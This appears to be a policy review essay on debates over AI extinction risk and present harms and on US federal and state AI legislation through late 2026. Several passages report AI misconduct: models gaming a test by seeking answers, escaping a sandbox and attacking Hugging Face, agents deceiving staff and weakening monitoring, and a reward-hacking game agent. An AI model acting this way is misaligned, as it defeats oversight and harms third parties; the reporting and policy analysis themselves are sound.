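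Brauner and Chan went further and denied that the two sets of problems compete. They traced both to common causes, including competitive pressure, weak accountability and the fact that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. One of their examples was a health system's algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. They proposed independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control over critical decisions and more money for safety research outside the industry.

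Barrett and Hendrix had made a similar argument two months earlier in *Safeguarding AI*, although they started from present harms and Brauner and Chan started from extinction. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that an auditor could look for both racial bias and attempts to escape human control, but would need different skills and tests for each, and somebody would have to decide how to divide the auditor's time. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

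### The charge of ideology

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), Nathalie Maréchal argues that policymakers are betting the economy and democracy on the doctrines of a "cult of AI" that includes the industry's leaders. Its members expect to create a conscious, all-knowing machine that will solve humanity's problems, and some hope to upload their minds and merge with it. She finds this thinking in SpaceX's pitch to investors before the company went public in June 2026. She ignored such beliefs until 2025 because they seemed too strange to be worth debating. She changed her mind because the believers now hold power and, in her view, want to replace democracy with rule by a few rich men.

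Maréchal draws on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping futurist beliefs that they say drive the pursuit of advanced AI:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropianism: an especially optimistic form of transhumanism that emerged in the late 1980s.
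- Singularitarianism: machines will surpass human intelligence, perhaps soon, and people should help bring this about safely.
- Cosmism (in its modern form): humans and their machines should spread through space and transform it.
- Rationalism: a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members worried about AI early on.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.
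- Longtermism: improving the far future is a moral priority, because so many people could live in it.

Hendrix had raised a similar idea in 2023, when he asked Bender and Hanna whether it had become one of the "articles of faith" that AI would lead humanity to the Promised Land. Bender agreed and said dissenters were treated as heretics. Hanna agreed that faith was part of it but gave more weight to money. She saw the belief as an ideology on top of the enormous sums investors were putting into AI.

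The charge of ideology is in tension with the charge of marketing. If executives sincerely believe that they are building a machine that might kill everyone, their warnings are not a sales trick, even if they also help sales. Barrett uses both explanations. He cites Merchant on doom marketing, then agrees with Cal Newport, who traces the executives' outlook to esoteric movements in Silicon Valley and thinks it conveniently relieves them of responsibility. The two explanations can be reconciled, since people sometimes believe what benefits them, but "misdirection play" suggests deliberate deception.

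A bigger difficulty is that the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true, so the fear of AI still has to be judged on the evidence. Origin can affect how much weight to give to agreement, since a hundred people who learned to fear AI from the same small community are weaker evidence than a hundred who reached that conclusion separately. The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things. Maréchal describes believers who think that building superintelligence as fast as possible is a moral duty, while Coxon left Anthropic because the industry was racing toward it.

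In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compares past predictions about AI with what happened, which is one way to judge the fear of extinction. He recalls a 2022 debate over whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the warnings, guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it easily, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. These results are strong evidence against anyone who expected AI to stall at its 2023 level, but they don't show that a more capable AI would turn on people.

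### The race with China

President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States must beat China. Barrett writes that this "makes no sense upon close scrutiny", and calls it a canard in his title. Silicon Valley has long made this argument. The AI Now Institute points to Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has since used the race to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

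The argument's usefulness to technology companies doesn't make it false, just as the usefulness of fear doesn't make extinction warnings false. A better objection, from an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, is that military technologies have always spread to other countries able to build them, and that AI should spread faster because digital technology is fairly easy to copy. On this view, the competition has no end point, and a country gains little by getting ahead for a while.

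Whether that is right depends largely on whether AI can improve itself. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. People who expect this have a reason to race that can't be rebutted by citing the history of earlier weapons. They also have a reason to stop, because winning would gain a country little if it couldn't control the AI it had built. The case for racing is strongest for someone who thinks AI will be both enormously powerful and reliably controllable.

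A slowdown would still work better if China joined it, and each government would want to know that the other was keeping its word. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) describes how little trust there is between the two countries. Musk called Coxon's resignation post a psy-op, a covert campaign to manipulate opinion. Sacks took the absence of similar "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign was manufactured. Chinese state media made the same accusation about American calls for AI safety. Elisabeth Siegel, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, does not say who is right. According to Hendrix's summary, she thinks the accusations thrive because nobody can independently check AI companies' claims. Miro Plueckebaum of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a guest on the panel Hendrix moderated that month, works on technical tools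 for such checks.

Another contributor, Johns Hopkins University master's student Howard Fei, proposed starting with a smaller agreement. Fei urged Presidents Trump and Xi to set limits on AI-enabled worms, malicious programs that copy themselves and adapt as they spread between networks. Such a worm would harm both countries, so they could agree on limits without agreeing about extinction risk.

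### Contributors who take loss of control seriously

Mark MacCarthy and David Beier criticize talk of extinction but take the underlying danger seriously. They call the coverage of Coxon's resignation a "distracting media frenzy", but they also call alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, an unsolved technical problem even for simple programs. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a standard example. Researchers trained an AI agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for collecting points, and it learned to go in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race.

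MacCarthy and Beier see the same fault in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models were supposed to solve a set of cybersecurity problems, but they looked online for the answers and for clues about how OpenAI was grading them. This would have done no harm if the sandbox, the closed test environment, had kept them off the internet. OpenAI gave the models plenty of time and computing power and did not monitor them, and they kept trying until they got out. Better controls might have contained them, but MacCarthy and Beier warn that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from even the best sandbox anyone can now build.

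They also offer an explanation for why people who fear AI keep building it. These developers think someone will inevitably create dangerous AI, so they should do it first. In 2015 Altman emailed Musk that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI was founded later that year on this reasoning. Under this explanation, the developers don't have to be running a cynical sales campaign or belong to a cult. They just have to trust themselves more than their rivals.

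MacCarthy and Beier doubt that companies can escape this trap by themselves, so they want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based rules for AI research. Their advice is more urgent than that of the Brookings commentary fifteen months earlier, which accepted existential risk as real but told policymakers to spend most of their time on other AI problems. The commentary said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and that there was therefore plenty of time. AI has progressed so quickly since then that this is no longer a good reason to wait.

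In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026) proposes a new corporate offense for preventable harm by AI agents. He notes that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that a person who did the same would have committed several crimes. But an AI is not a legal person, and American and English law generally require a guilty mind in some human who works for a company to convict the company. Hugging Face did not sue, either. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. Under Slabe's proposal, a conviction would condemn the company publicly, and a court could order it to withdraw a model or reform its safety program under supervision.

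The threat of prosecution might make companies more careful with their tests, and fewer escapes would mean fewer chances of a catastrophe. But courts can only punish companies for incidents that humanity survives, so anyone who considers extinction a serious possibility also needs rules that apply before the harm, as MacCarthy and Beier propose.

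## What have Hendrix and Tech Policy Press said about AI laws?

Since 2023 Tech Policy Press has covered the debate over whether AI companies, the states or the federal government should write the rules that apply before any harm occurs. Apart from the recommendations in *Safeguarding AI*, Hendrix has mostly published records of the debate, such as transcripts, trackers and round-ups of expert opinion, while contributors have taken sides.

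### The Senate consults the industry

On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing current AI. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing, *Transcript*, the same day. Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

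The two proposals suit different dangers. Licenses for powerful models could address loss of control, which might happen before a model goes on sale. Rules on uses can protect a job applicant from a biased screening program, even if the program runs on a small model. States later passed many laws about uses and very few about models.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the threats became real. Barrett and Hendrix made a similar argument a few weeks later. Senator Dick Durbin was less hopeful and said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

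Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were not enough, so he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) listed who attended each forum and interviewed participants afterwards, which gave outsiders some idea of who was advising the Senate.

The first forum drew the most criticism. About 60% of its 22 guests were public figures from well-known technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions, and reporters could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". The advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organizations in the room, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI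 forum* (2023). Some later forums were more balanced. Union leaders made up a third of the guests at the one on jobs. Miller counted two civil society groups and one union among the 21 guests at the last forum, which was on national security.

The eighth forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Schumer gave each of the 17 guests half a minute to state their probabilities of doom and of hope from AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told Miller that several people put doom at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. One would expect the opposite if companies profit from fear, as Brian Merchant argued. But this is one participant's account of a closed meeting, and investors may tell senators something different from what companies tell customers.

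When the forums ended, their hosts said it was up to the committees to write bills. President Biden had already issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California's first attempt

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, the kind of law that Congress had only discussed. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to plan how to prevent catastrophes, submit those plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

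On August 23, 2024, Tech Policy Press published two articles about the bill, one arguing that it was too strict and the other that it was too weak. It linked each article to the other.

Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, objected to the reforms because of their effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes such models. He wrote that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after skilled criminals had spent $10 million modifying it. No developer can guarantee that for files on other people's computers, so he expected few to release open models.

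Brooks also argued that the European Union's AI Act required disclosure but did not regulate what models can do or who may distribute them. He wrote that the EU had taken three years and thousands of amendments to balance oversight and openness, while California would take less than six months. He understated the scope of the European law, which also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

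Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. They had admired the original bill, but in *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) they complained that industry lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Amendments had removed a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue a negligent developer before anything went wrong. They compared this to holding an oil company responsible for its drilling practices only after a spill. They still hoped lawmakers would build on the bill if it passed, but feared that lawmakers would consider the matter settled.

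Both complaints could be right, since a law can require something impossible and still punish failure too late. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason, saying it could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

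### The state AI law moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any computational process used to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

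On May 22, Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported the vote in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The next day, Hendrix (2025) published eight short statements about the measure's scope and definitions in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. Six opposed the moratorium and two supported it.

The supporters were Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, two think tanks that favor light regulation. Thierer wrote his statement for Tech Policy Press, and the same statement is on R Street's website under the title of Hendrix's round-up.

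Thierer wrote that more than 1,000 AI measures were pending across the country and threatened "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", which would discourage investment and new businesses. But these were proposals, and most bills never become law. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports replied, in effect, that existing state laws covered narrow subjects such as self-driving cars and mental health chatbots, so many developers might not have to comply with any. The co-directors of the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, added that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography and half had laws against deceptive election material. They considered these rules modest, and legislators had passed them despite heavy lobbying.

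The contributors also disagreed about what the moratorium would do to older laws. Thierer said that states could still use their consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws against AI companies. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) doubted it because of how the House had written the exemption. Apart from laws with criminal penalties, which had their own exemption, a state law had to meet three conditions, which he paraphrased roughly as follows:

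- It removes barriers to AI or uses AI to streamline tasks such as zoning and licensing.
- It imposes no substantive duties on AI, for example on design, data handling or liability, unless it treats all technology alike.
- It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and treats all technology alike.

The House had joined the conditions with "and". A civil rights law treats all technology alike but does not remove barriers to AI, so under Venzke's reading it would fail the first condition. Chilson was sure that the drafters did not intend to block such laws. Venzke answered that courts would follow the text, and noted that the House had revised other parts of the provision but kept the "and". His reading would have put many ordinary laws at risk, which makes Thierer's reassurance hard to rely on.

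Jake Karr, who directed a technology law clinic at New York University, opposed the moratorium but sympathized with one idea behind it. He thought states had passed many rash technology laws that courts might strike down, and that broad privacy and consumer laws had worked better than laws aimed specifically at AI.

None of the eight statements mentioned extinction, but Brookman thought SB 1047 had been one of the main motives for the moratorium. The moratorium would have blocked state rules on catastrophic risks as well as rules on deepfakes and biased hiring, so people who disagreed about which dangers mattered most shared a reason to oppose it.

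Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who contributed to the round-up, also wrote a longer article with two colleagues, *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* (Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph, 2025). They argued that Congress was restraining the states without replacing their laws, and cited a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general who had made the same complaint. They said the beneficiaries would be large AI developers, which preferred a weak or delayed federal standard to strict state laws.

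Rotenberg and colleagues wanted a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed. This would protect people in states that had done nothing, but it would not satisfy Thierer, because all fifty states could still add different rules. Rotenberg and colleagues accepted that drawback because they thought communities faced different risks and uniformity was not always desirable.

Ted Cruz led several weeks of revisions to make the proposed moratorium on state AI laws comply with Senate rules, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. He also negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, but she abandoned the compromise. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, that removed the moratorium. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on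 State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that consumer groups, unions, faith groups and state officials from both parties had opposed the moratorium.

Senators agreed less than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself urged the Senate to drop the measure after his deal collapsed. Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy.

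### New state laws and a presidential order

California tried again that September, when Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to Tech Brew's *What California’s landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025). Large developers must publish a yearly account of how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and all frontier developers must report on a new model's capabilities and risk assessments before releasing it. They must also notify the state of critical incidents. The law protects whistleblowers too, but it is mostly about disclosure and is much milder than SB 1047, which Eleveld and Jaisimha had already found toothless. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish safety plans and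 report serious incidents.

That same month, Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order after Congress had refused to do so. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. Many headlines said he had blocked them, which Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) dismissed as a failure of basic civics. A president can sue a state, but an executive order cannot repeal its laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal preemption effort since then, makes the same argument, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

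### Self-policing in 2026

The Trump administration had no strict federal rules to offer in exchange. It wanted frontier developers to police themselves under a voluntary program, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which Hendrix co-wrote. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

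On October 16 federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for testing AI agents, including keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Four days later OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring during internal coding work. The advice may have come too late for OpenAI to act on it, but the incident shows how much depends on whether companies follow it. The Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers, as Barrett and Hendrix had urged in 2023. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents and their safeguards.

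That month, Anthropic gave congressional offices its own draft bill, under which registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed an immediate and predictable danger of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or its own escape. The draft would also have preempted some state laws, including SB 53.

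AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. One of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said the company would update the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. The episode partly supports Rotenberg and colleagues' suspicion about what AI companies want from federal law, although mandatory outside evaluations go further than the disclosures SB 53 requires.

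### Chatbots and data centers

Two present harms drew wide public interest to AI law. One involved companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In 2025 she joined other bereaved parents in opposing the moratorium, which she said would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Blackburn also cited the exploitation of children as one of her reasons for abandoning the deal with Cruz.

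In Hendrix's round-up, Karr cited claims against Character.AI as evidence that general consumer and injury laws could be used against AI companies. But a lawsuit like Garcia's can begin only after a child has been hurt. In October 2025 California passed a law that applies before anyone is hurt. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Randolph praised a Utah law for regulating mental health chatbots. That law bars the chatbots' makers from selling the personal information they collect.

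The other harm came from data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) complained that the industry's demand for energy was overriding households' needs. By November 2026 data centers had become an election issue. Marwick wrote that Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, and Annie Andrews, a new senator from South Carolina, had both campaigned for a moratorium on building them, and that voters around the country had approved ballot measures to curb them. Marwick thinks data centers are the industry's weak spot because people can see them and organize against them.

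Hendrix (2026) reported in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the figure doesn't show how much either one mattered by itself. In a more specific CBS exit poll, substantial majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a data center in their own community.

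Human extinction also came up in the campaign, as a reason to resent the AI industry. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked Silicon Valley titans who warn that their AI might end humanity while they "dig bunkers for themselves."

Hendrix was unusually open about his hopes in that newsletter. He expected hearings into harms from government overreach and "corporate greed and irresponsibility", and called the coming months a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" on technology and democracy. He did not say which AI law Congress should pass first. In the article he summarized, Jenna Ruddock of the advocacy group Free Press was more cautious, noting that the industry's investments in data centers were still growing even as communities blocked individual projects.

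### Preemption after the midterms

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, but the idea has remained under discussion since the 99 to 1 vote. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) covers an early December panel where a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated preemption.

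According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which Hendrix also co-wrote, the midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but the party has not agreed on how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the next House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint House and Senate committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

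Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, and the new majorities are short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him, so a federal standard will probably need Republican support.
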